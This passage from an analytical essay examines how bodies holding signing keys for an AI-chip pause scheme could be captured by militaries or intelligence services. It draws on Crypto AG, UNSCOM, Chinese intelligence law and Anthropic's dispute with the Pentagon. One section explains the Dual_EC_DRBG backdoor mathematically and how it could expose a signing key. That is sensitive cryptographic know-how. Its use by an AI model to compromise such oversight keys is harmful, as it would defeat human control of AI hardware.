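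A ceiling on the military share of an agency's budget is easy to check if the accounts are public, but it can mislead. The Atomic Energy Commission saved money by handing its last weapons to the military. This would have slightly lowered its military share, which would have counted as an improvement even though civilians had given up their remaining custody of the weapons. At ESA, the new programme makes up roughly 5% of the money ministers committed in Bremen. Whether it breaks a 5% ceiling would depend on how much of it counts as military.

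CERN's barriers suit physics, where the aim is to keep military researchers out of a project. They are less suitable for protecting a key, because the danger may come from someone in charge of both the civilian and military sides. The energy secretary could order the department's civilian staff to sign for the sake of the weapons programme, however well the laboratories were separated. To prevent this, the office that holds the key would need its own head, budget and premises, and nobody else in the agency could be allowed to give it orders or dismiss its staff. It would be simpler to make the office a separate organization.

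A charter ban is the strongest of the three if its wording is like CERN's and the key holder's managers cannot change it. It should also forbid anyone outside the key holder's staff from having custody of the secret key. A similar rule in the 1946 Act would have forced presidents to ask Congress before transferring weapons to the military. Congress might have agreed, since the need for speed was real, but it would have had to change the law. Without such a rule, presidents could act by directives that were often secret.

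Banning a key holder from working for militaries would limit its access to expertise. Some of the people who know most about locks that can withstand a hostile government work at nuclear weapons laboratories such as Sandia, which developed the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. The key holder could still use Sandia's published research and hire its former engineers, but it could not take part in a joint project to protect warheads and AI chips with the same technology, even if that were the cheapest way to build a good lock.

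## Ties to intelligence services

A charter that bans work for militaries would not necessarily prevent a spy agency from controlling the key. The CIA is a civilian agency, so if it secretly ran one of the three bodies in Buterin's scheme, that body could still meet the non-military condition.

### Whether intelligence services are military

The answer depends on the country, because governments place similar intelligence work under different ministries:

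| Country | In the defence ministry or armed forces | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA), Defense Intelligence Agency | CIA, Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| United Kingdom | Defence Intelligence | MI5, MI6, GCHQ |
| France | DGSE, Directorate of Military Intelligence | DGSI |
| Russia | GRU | SVR, FSB |
| China | Intelligence bureau of the Joint Staff Department | Ministry of State Security |

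The NSA and GCHQ both intercept communications and break codes. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and has always been led by a general or an admiral, whereas GCHQ answers to the foreign secretary. France's DGSE and Britain's MI6 both run spies abroad, but only the DGSE belongs to a defence ministry. The parent ministry test would therefore exclude a key holder run by the DGSE but admit one run by MI6.

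The other tests for a military organization work little better for intelligence services. The CIA is not an armed service and no general commands it. The budget test is ambiguous, because Congress has traditionally hidden most of the CIA's money inside the Defense Department's budget. Russia's SVR and FSB report to the president, but many of their officers have military status under Russian law.

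A narrow reading of the condition would admit a body run by the CIA, MI6 or China's Ministry of State Security. This would defeat the condition's purpose, because civilian intelligence services have much the same interest as armed forces in keeping the chips running. In 2013, for example, the CIA signed a cloud-computing contract with Amazon, reportedly worth $600 million, and a soft pause would stop rented AI chips too. The CIA has also carried out hundreds of drone strikes, so it can be hard to distinguish from an armed force.

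A treaty should count intelligence services as military for this purpose. American law already does something similar in the export rule on military end users and in the amended Section 1260H.

These services are best defined by what they do, because a government can change a service's status without changing its work. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service reported to the army's general staff until 2001, when it became a civilian office under the defence minister. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates and comments on a parliamentary inquiry, the service continued after the change to exploit its secret knowledge that the CIA owned a Swiss cipher company.

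### The secret owners of Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company from 1970. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained internal histories from both services and exposed the operation in February 2020.

The Post's article, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, traces the arrangement to a 1951 dinner in Washington. Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company brought out an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Its output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, except in the secure versions that went to friendly governments.

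The CIA and the BND bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which require no owner's name in the registration documents. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's involvement. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

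Hundreds of Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned the company. In 1992 Iran arrested one of them, the salesman Hans Bühler, and held him for almost a year. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993 (Nehring, 2020, *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*), and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

A check for military owners would have cleared Crypto AG even if the share register had listed its real owners, the CIA and the BND. Both are civilian services, and the BND is under the German chancellery. The company's military tie was to the NSA, which designed the machines but owned no shares.

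The Swiss inquiry shows how few people need to know about such a tie. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, found that the foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG. Only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew, and the service told no defence minister until 2019. In 1994 and 1995 the federal police tried and failed to find out who owned the company, although the intelligence service already knew. The service used its knowledge to break the encryption itself, later with American consent, so the delegation concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that the delegation also blamed the cabinet for weak supervision.

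The CIA could not buy shares in an international body, but it could control one of the body's suppliers. A key holder that bought its signing equipment from a company like Crypto AG could lose its secret key without any wrongdoing by its staff. Moving to a neutral country would not help much. The delegation warned that foreign services may want to use Swiss companies as cover because Swiss neutrality inspires trust, and Swiss law permits this if the Swiss service takes part and the targets are abroad.

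The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines, because they suspected its Western ties. Russia and China would have good reason to be just as wary of a Swiss key holder.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying their salaries. According to the Mail & Guardian, this left the staff open to the charge that their first loyalty was to their own countries.

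In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy. There were two operations, and the evidence for them differs. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the Clinton administration confirmed the first, in which it installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages between Iraqi security services. UNSCOM knew about this operation, which was meant to help it find hidden weapons.

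The second operation remained an allegation. In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing unnamed US officials, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed in 1996 to carry pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. The antennas were allegedly meant to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. This had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM reportedly didn't know about it. A White House spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had left UNSCOM uninformed. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and UNSCOM's current and former heads all denied knowing about such an operation.

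Annan's spokesman had dismissed an earlier report as "only rumours". But the same statement, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999), conceded that the charges, if true, would damage disarmament work in Iraq and elsewhere. Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, later said that some colleagues had probably spied for their governments. According to the NZ Herald, he remembered a team member who made too many copies of documents and others who broke the rules by visiting their embassies at night.

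The alleged eavesdropping in 1996 depended on technicians, who would have been easy to overlook in a check of the inspectors. A key holder should therefore apply its staffing rules to anyone who installs or repairs its equipment, including contractors.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and a year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its rules drew on the work of a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, which had recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly where it could and make limited use of staff lent free by governments. UNMOVIC (2003) describes the commission's staff as UN employees. Iraqi oil exports, rather than government contributions, funded the commission.

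Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, also promised to throw out anyone he found working for another agency. The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* reports that he drew his 270 staff from 44 countries, about three times as many as UNSCOM had. Only a quarter came from UNSCOM, and 10% were American.

These rules removed an obvious conflict of loyalty but could not rule out spying, and Blix refused to guarantee that there was none. Before the war of 2003, a US official showed him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb, and Blix believed the photographs could only have come from inside his own office. MacAskill quotes him in *Blix I was a target too* as saying that a member of staff might have handed them over or somebody might have broken into the secure fax.

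The new rules didn't satisfy Iraq either. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused the inspectors of "pure intelligence work", which the UN denied, according to RFE/RL (2003). He would probably have said this under any staffing rules, but UNSCOM's history made the accusation easier to believe.

### NIST and the Dual_EC standard

An intelligence service can also influence a body by advising it. NIST, the US standards institute, writes cryptographic standards that companies around the world adopt. The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* section requires NIST to consult the NSA, the Defense Department and others when it develops security standards for federal agencies, but does not require it to follow their advice.

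In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods of generating random numbers, which computers need for making secret keys. One of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses two fixed public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number $s_i$. Writing $x(A)$ for the first coordinate of a point $A$, each step computes

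$$r_i = x(s_iQ), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_iP).$$

The generator outputs $r_i$ with 16 bits removed and keeps $s_{i+1}$ as its next secret number. This is safe only if nobody knows a number $d$ for which $P=dQ$. Somebody who does can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, reconstruct the point $s_iQ$, and multiply it by $d$:

$$d(s_iQ) = s_i(dQ) = s_iP.$$

The first coordinate of the result is $s_{i+1}$, which lets the attacker predict all later output. The attacker needs only a little more output to tell which guess was right.

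Whoever chooses $P$ and $Q$ can easily arrange to know $d$, and it is practically impossible for anyone else to tell. The NSA supplied both points. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger in 2007, but the generator stayed in the standard. In September 2013, press reports based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness, which the agency has never publicly admitted. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it.

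NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers, to review how it makes standards. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), identified procedural weaknesses but did not rule on the NSA's motives. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, because NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice "and reject it when warranted". According to Threatpost, the experts who examined the case found that NIST had relied too heavily on NSA cryptographers and paid too little attention to outside criticism. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that Ron Rivest, one of those experts, thought the generator itself might have done little damage because few people used it, but that the harm to NIST's credibility was considerable.

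A generator like this could do much worse damage to a key holder. Several common signature schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, and anyone who learns that number can work out the secret key with simple algebra. If the signing equipment took these numbers from Dual_EC and also sent some of the generator's output over the internet, as many security protocols do, anyone who knew $d$ could calculate the key and sign in the key holder's name.

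The strict definition of affiliation would miss a duty to consult, which involves no ownership, control, money, contract or staff, so such a duty should be on the list. Banning consultation would probably go too far, since the NSA employs some of the world's best cryptographers and its advice is often good. NIST lacked both enough in-house expertise to notice when the advice was bad and a rule requiring it to answer its critics.

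### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, was accused in 2025 of passing confidential information to an intelligence service. In June, Iran's intelligence ministry claimed to have obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Iranian state media reported that, according to the documents, the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later murdered, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, had coordinated with Israeli officials.

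On 12 June the agency's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day and killed several nuclear scientists. Iranian officials then accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation, and the inspectors left within days.

Grossi rejected the charge that the agency was to blame for the war. He told CBS that nobody could believe one of its reports had caused it, and that the report's contents were not new.

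No independent investigation has publicly confirmed that the agency gave Israel any names. Israel could also have learned many of them elsewhere, so finding them in an Israeli file would be weak evidence that the agency supplied them. For example, Fereydoon Abbasi, one of the scientists killed in June 2025, had been on a published UN sanctions list since 2007 and had later run Iran's atomic energy organization.

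The evidence that information went from Israel to the agency is much stronger. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel shared material from it. That September, Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. The agency's inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. The agency had used intelligence from a rival of Iran as a lead and checked it with its own evidence, but Iran saw any reliance on Israeli intelligence as taking sides.

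The agency lost its access to Iran over the accusation, which nobody had to prove. A key holder is less exposed to this risk because it can sign or refuse to sign without entering anyone's country. But a government that believed a similar accusation against a key holder could threaten to leave the scheme, and one that didn't believe it might use it as a pretext to do the same.

### Today's AI institutes and the US task force

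The government bodies that know most about dangerous AI already work with intelligence services. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the centre its present name and role and told it to coordinate its evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, among others.

The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry. Since February 2025, its announced partners have included the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the taskforce from which the institute grew.

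Both institutes would pass the parent ministry test. The strict definition would exclude either one if it received money or staff from its military partners, or from many of its other partners if intelligence services count as military. As national bodies, the institutes couldn't hold a key in Buterin's scheme. But in November 2024 they launched an international network with counterparts from seven other countries and the European Union. Governments looking for a technically capable key holder might well suggest this network. The middle definition would let its members keep their security partners as long as nobody from those partners could take part in a signing decision or reach the secret key.

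The newest American body has even closer ties to the intelligence services. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the trade commission's chairman as leading it jointly with Clayton.

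The task force has an obvious military tie through its Pentagon official. Without that one member, it would have no military tie under a narrow reading of the condition, even though its leader oversees all of American intelligence, including the NSA.

So far, the task force has acted much like a regulator. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that it is concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Trump may have wanted an experienced regulator more than a spy chief. But if the task force chose the American delegate to a key holder's board, the delegate would still answer to an official whose agencies depend on the chips.

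### Receiving intelligence without returning it

The most serious objection to keeping intelligence services at a distance is that they may have the only evidence of a danger, such as a hidden data centre. A key holder that had no contact with them might sign every week because nobody had told it about the danger.

The Amorim panel faced the same problem in Iraq and recommended that the relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only". Blix put this into practice. He explained in a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, *Anticipating Inspections*, that a single officer would receive all intelligence and assess it critically. Blix could see it too, but no one else would see it without the provider's permission, and UNMOVIC would give nothing in return.

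Blix admitted that the flow of information could not be completely one-way, because inspectors might have to tell the intelligence services what interested them. If a key holder asked the CIA about one Chinese laboratory, for example, the CIA would learn that the laboratory was under suspicion. The key holder could avoid most of this disclosure by sending every service the same list of questions on a fixed schedule.

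Selective reporting is a bigger problem, and a one-way rule does nothing to prevent it. A service that wanted the chips to keep running could hold back alarming evidence. Suppose that the key holder initially puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and that the service never raises a false alarm. The service's silence would lower that estimate to about 1% if it reports real dangers 90% of the time, but only to about 9% if it reports them 10% of the time.

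Services may also pass on alarming reports that are wrong. Blix said in June 2003 that UNMOVIC had found something at only three of the sites intelligence services had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. A service whose country was behind in AI would have a motive to exaggerate, because a pause would help that country catch up. Reports from rival countries would help correct for both kinds of bias, but the key holder would also need its own technical staff to assess them, as NIST did to assess the NSA's advice.

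Blix's rule that providers must approve any further use of their information would need changing. If it applied to decisions about signing, a service could hand over evidence of danger and then forbid the key holder to act on it. The provider should be able to block publication of its evidence, but the key holder must remain free to refuse to sign because of it. Other governments would then have to accept some refusals without hearing the full reasons, and would probably resent it.

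A one-way arrangement should still work better for a key holder than it did for weapons inspectors. The inspectors visited military sites and interviewed scientists, so they gathered a great deal that a spy would want. A key holder that only signs messages has little worth stealing apart from the key. It could stay that way by leaving data centre inspections to a separate organization and reading the conclusions. The officer who deals with the intelligence services should have no access to the signing equipment. The host country would also have to exempt the key holder from any law that compels organizations to help its spies.

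## State direction and military-civil fusion

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so it could require a key holder to help China's spies. China also has a national strategy, military-civil fusion, for drawing civilian companies and universities into military work. Some American politicians have concluded that no Chinese organization is really civilian.

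This matters to the chip scheme even though Buterin wanted international bodies to hold the keys, because a body that China trusted would need Chinese staff and probably Chinese technical advice. The same reasoning could exclude organizations in many other countries, because their governments can compel assistance too.

### Origins, tools and changing names

Military-civil fusion grew out of a policy, begun by Deng Xiaoping in 1978, that mainly encouraged state-owned arms manufacturers to make civilian goods. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the present strategy to Hu Jintao, who introduced it in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the strategy aims to integrate the military and civilian sectors so that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can draw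 on civilian technology and private firms can compete for its contracts.

In January 2017 Xi set up a central commission of the Communist Party to steer the policy and connect civilian institutions to the PLA, and became the commission's chairman. He also heads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

The commission's tools are mostly incentives. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Washington think tank CNAS, counts more than 35 investment funds created since 2015. Their expected total was about $68.5 billion, though some may have overstated how much they had. Companies also need a state certificate to develop or produce advanced weapons, and only about 1,000 private companies had one in 2016. New public platforms let civilian firms bid for military contracts. Some universities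 have joint programmes with SASTIND, the defence-industry regulator, and receive laboratory funding from departments of the Central Military Commission.

Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" much less. According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article, Beijing stopped talking about the strategy because it had become a major irritant in relations with the United States, but kept pursuing it. The outline of China's new five-year plan, issued in March 2026, has a chapter on "Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities", as translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, describes this as the successor to fusion. A treaty that barred participants in "military-civil fusion" by name would therefore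 already be out of date.

### How far fusion reaches

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They counted as AI-related anything that supported AI or autonomous systems, from language models to drones. They found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

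Of these 338 suppliers, 243 (72%) were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report any state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but the contracts were small, totaling $100.8 million, or about 26% of the recorded value. In contrast, 40 state-owned companies received $242.9 million (63%), and universities and institutes received the rest.

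The data have large gaps. Secret contracts are missing, over a quarter of the notices give no value, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the 243 companies have state ties that their websites don't mention. The researchers also sampled only military suppliers, so the 72% describes who supplies the PLA and cannot show what share of Chinese companies do so.

CNAS cites an estimate by Chinese experts that 2% of private high-tech companies did defence work as of 2019, mainly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. Kania and Laskai argue that Americans have mistaken the goal of military-civil fusion for its result. In their account, Xi made fusion a national strategy because earlier reforms had stalled. State-owned arms companies protected their monopoly, and private firms found the licensing and secrecy rules cumbersome and commercial work more lucrative.

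The 2% estimate is now seven years old, and CSET's contract data suggest that newer companies have since gained ground, although McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether fusion policy was the cause. In later testimony to a congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) put more stress on the policy's importance, calling it "a consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. This is compatible with the earlier argument, since a policy can be important but unfinished, as this one still seems to be. Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* reports that the 2026 plan calls for "green channels" to bring civilian firms into military supply, and that such firms often remain shut out.

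These averages don't help much in judging the institutions most likely to advise or staff a key holder. Most Chinese companies do no work for the PLA, but leading AI universities do. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 of the contracts in CSET's data, and Tsinghua University won seven. East China Normal University, which an Australian register of defence ties rates as low risk, won five. These contracts would make all three fail the strict definition of affiliation, regardless of one's view of state direction.

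### Whether any Chinese body is non-military

A harder case is a Chinese institute with no military contracts, money or staff. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must by law share technology with the military. If so, the institute's clean record would be irrelevant. The argument for excluding it has three premises:

1. Chinese law lets the state compel any organization in the country to help it.
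2. Party committees inside organizations can make them comply.
3. A body that a state can direct is affiliated with that state's military.

The usual evidence for the first premise is Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help, and Article 5 includes military intelligence among them. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing from Sweden's national China centre, notes that a draft of the law listed the kinds of organization covered. The final text refers only to organizations, apparently to avoid leaving any out. Carlsson concludes that the law also covers foreign companies' operations in China.

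China's National Intelligence Law only partly fits a key holder, because it concerns intelligence work, which Article 11 describes as collecting information about foreign-linked threats to China. An order to sign next week's authorization would be hard to describe as intelligence work, though an order to let an engineer copy the secret key would be easier. Article 28 punishes obstructing intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges, but sets no separate penalty for declining to help. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) calls the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended", so an official could probably interpret them broadly.

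China's security legislation requires citizens and organizations to give necessary support to state security organs, the police and "relevant military organs", according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. However, CNAS finds that none of these laws makes participation in fusion compulsory. Chinese legislators put a law to promote fusion on their agenda in 2012 and had still not passed one when Kania and Laskai wrote.

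The first premise still holds in practice, because the Chinese state doesn't need a statute to compel cooperation. Carlsson argues that the intelligence law mostly confirmed an existing practice, and that people find it hard to refuse because of the balance of power. CNAS concludes that the government could force a company to hand over a technology if it really wanted to.

The second premise is strongest for public universities, where Chinese law puts the president under the leadership of the Party committee, and weaker for companies. CNAS cites research finding that even state-owned companies don't always follow Party orders and often comply only symbolically. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it responded slowly and then delivered the data on paper. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme.

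These examples show that Chinese companies have some room to resist, but they concern commercial data and date from before 2021. In November 2020 the government showed what it can do to a disobedient company when it halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Alibaba's founder publicly criticized financial regulators. An order about the country's AI chips during an emergency would be harder to evade than a request for taxi records.

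The argument fails at its third premise, which equates the power to direct an organization with actual direction, and the state with the military. The distinction between state and military is thin in China, where Xi heads both the Party and the army, but it still exists. Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* points out that the Central Military Commission alone directs military intelligence, so an order from a civilian ministry doesn't necessarily come from the PLA.

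The loose definition from the Xiaomi case also covers organizations under common control with a military. Read literally, it would include any Chinese university under Party leadership, because the Party also controls the PLA. It would even include NIST, because the US president is in charge of both NIST and the Pentagon.

### How much an unused power matters

The earlier calculation gave a non-military body a probability $b$ of refusing to sign when the danger is real, and a military-affiliated body a probability $a$. Suppose now that whenever the non-military body decides to refuse, its government orders it to sign with probability $p$, and that it obeys with probability $c$. Its real chance of refusing falls to

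$$b(1-pc).$$

With the same made-up values of $b=0.6$ and $a=0.2$, the body is no better than a military-affiliated one once $pc$ reaches two thirds. The strong claim about China is, in effect, that $p$ and $c$ are both close to 1.

A key holder's record is weak evidence about $p$. A government might leave a key holder alone for 500 weeks because it wanted the signature and always got it. It would have a reason to interfere only in the week when the key holder decided to refuse. The absence of orders could also mean that the staff know what the government wants and never go against it. The record would be more informative if the key holder had defied its government before and survived.

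The value of $c$ depends on what happens to people who disobey an order. It should be lower where they can ask a court to cancel the order, tell the press about it, and keep their jobs and freedom in the meantime.

### Compelled assistance in the United States and Britain

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, lets the US president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. Donald Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators, and Joe Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report their largest training runs. A government lawyer might argue that the Act covers a key holder's weekly signature because it is a service needed for national defence, though no court has considered this argument.

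American courts have come close to deciding whether the government can compel a company to sign software. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. An iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's digital signature, so Apple would have had to write a special version and sign it. Apple refused and contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone. Shortly before that, a magistrate in a separate New York case ruled that the All Writs Act of 1789, the law behind the order, did not give courts the power to compel such help. No higher court settled the disagreement.

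Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers order telecommunications operators to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied. A senior judge has to approve the order, and the company is forbidden to reveal it. In February 2025 newspapers reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the encrypted backup feature from British users and brought a legal challenge.

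| Law | What the state can demand | How an organization can resist |
|---|---|---|
| China's National Intelligence Law | Help with intelligence work | It can report abuses, but the law provides no procedure for contesting a demand in court |
| US Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders | It can go to court and to the press |
| US All Writs Act | Help in carrying out a court's orders | It can appeal, usually in public |
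| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Technical help with access to communications | It can seek a review or go to a tribunal, but not to the press |

So the power to compel is common. The laws differ mainly in the chance of resisting it, and even on this point Britain's secret orders fall somewhere between the American and Chinese laws.

### Anthropic's refusal

The clearest recent case of an organization defying a military was in the United States. The AI company Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. Its terms ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

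Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply, or to label it a "supply chain risk", which would stop military contractors from using its products in their defence work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused and said the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

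Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

In that confrontation, the Pentagon threatened to use its power to direct the company but did not use it. The company refused, argued its case in public and won at least some protection from a court. There is no well-known case of a Chinese company openly refusing the PLA and then suing. This contrast is good evidence that $c$ is lower in the United States than in China.

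Anthropic was also a military supplier when it refused, so a tie to a military doesn't always determine how an organization behaves. But Anthropic was defending limits on future uses, whereas a key holder that refused to sign would be taking away systems the armed forces already relied on, and would presumably face much more pressure.

The government's most effective pressure on Anthropic was commercial and required no law on compelled assistance. Anthropic could survive losing federal business because it had many other customers. A small institute funded by one government grant might give in before anyone issued an order. A check for military affiliation should therefore cover funding from the whole government, not just the defence ministry.

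### China's account of its policy

China's government presents fusion as ordinary coordination between economic growth and national defence. Xi told the Party congress in 2017 that efforts to make the country prosperous and its military strong should "go hand in hand". Foreign ministry spokespeople have called this a common international practice and said the United States does the same. Officials cite Article 8 of the intelligence law, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect people's rights. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not do so.

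The Chinese government also objects to American lists of Chinese military companies, arguing that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese competitors. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reports that the Pentagon's list under Section 1260H grew from 134 entities to 188 in June 2026. The additions included Alibaba and Baidu, which strongly reject the label, and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon removed the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC in February and put them back in June. Their ties to the PLA can hardly have changed twice in four months, which supports the complaint that politics influences the list.

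The charge of hypocrisy is partly justified. According to CNAS, Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system, and regard the United States as having the highest level of it. A Chinese list of "American military companies" based on comparable standards could include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which share the Pentagon's cloud contract.

It is less persuasive on whether a company could resist the state. Xiaomi challenged its American label in an American court and won. Li's assurance may have been sincere, but it described the government's intentions in 2019, and a key holder needs protection if those intentions change.

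### Which national bodies would be left

If the third premise applied to every country, it would disqualify every organization in a country with armed forces, because any such government can requisition property or issue emergency orders. That would leave only organizations in the twenty or so countries without a military, such as Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948. But a Costa Rican institute would probably have little expertise in AI chips, and a larger country could pressure its government. Iceland has no army either, but it belongs to NATO.

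A test of actual direction, by contrast, would be too lenient. It would admit many bodies, including some in China, based on records from years when nobody had a reason to interfere.

A better test would be whether a government could secretly order the body to sign, and whether the body could contest the order before obeying it. This test names no country. Most Chinese bodies would fail it, and so would a British company subject to secret notices. A private American university might formally pass, but its dependence on federal grants would expose it to the kind of pressure that Anthropic faced. Any government could help its institutions pass by legally exempting them from secret orders and giving them access to a court.

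China could reasonably object that such an exemption would count for less there than elsewhere. If Carlsson and CNAS are right that the Chinese state's power over organizations doesn't depend on statutes, changing a statute would not remove that power. The test would treat the laws of all countries equally and still exclude Chinese bodies more often. That outcome is defensible, but it amounts to a judgement about China's political system, and a treaty that needed China's signature could not easily include it. This is a strong reason to follow Buterin and look for a body outside any one country's legal system.

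### International staff and their home governments

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter bars the secretary-general and UN staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Other international organizations have similar rules. Interpol, for example, bars its staff from accepting instructions from governments and requires members of its executive committee, including its president, to represent the organization rather than their own countries.

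Meng Hongwei was China's vice-minister of public security when Interpol's members elected him president in 2016, and he kept his ministry post. On 25 September 2018 he flew from France, where Interpol has its headquarters, to China and disappeared. His wife reported him missing to the French police. On 7 October the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. In January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking about $2 million in bribes. The court said he had admitted guilt. His wife says the case was political.

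There is no public evidence that China detained Meng to change a decision by Interpol. The secretary-general, a German, ran the organization from day to day, so the detention had little effect on its work. But Interpol lost its president within two weeks, and its rules on independence did not prevent this. An agreement with a host country can give staff immunity in that country, but Meng was detained in his own.

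Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat and former UN under-secretary-general, gave more direct evidence of divided loyalty. He said on Chinese state television in 2018 that he had the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa removed from a UN forum in 2017, and that he would defend China's interests in such matters. Article 100 still bound him when he had Isa removed.

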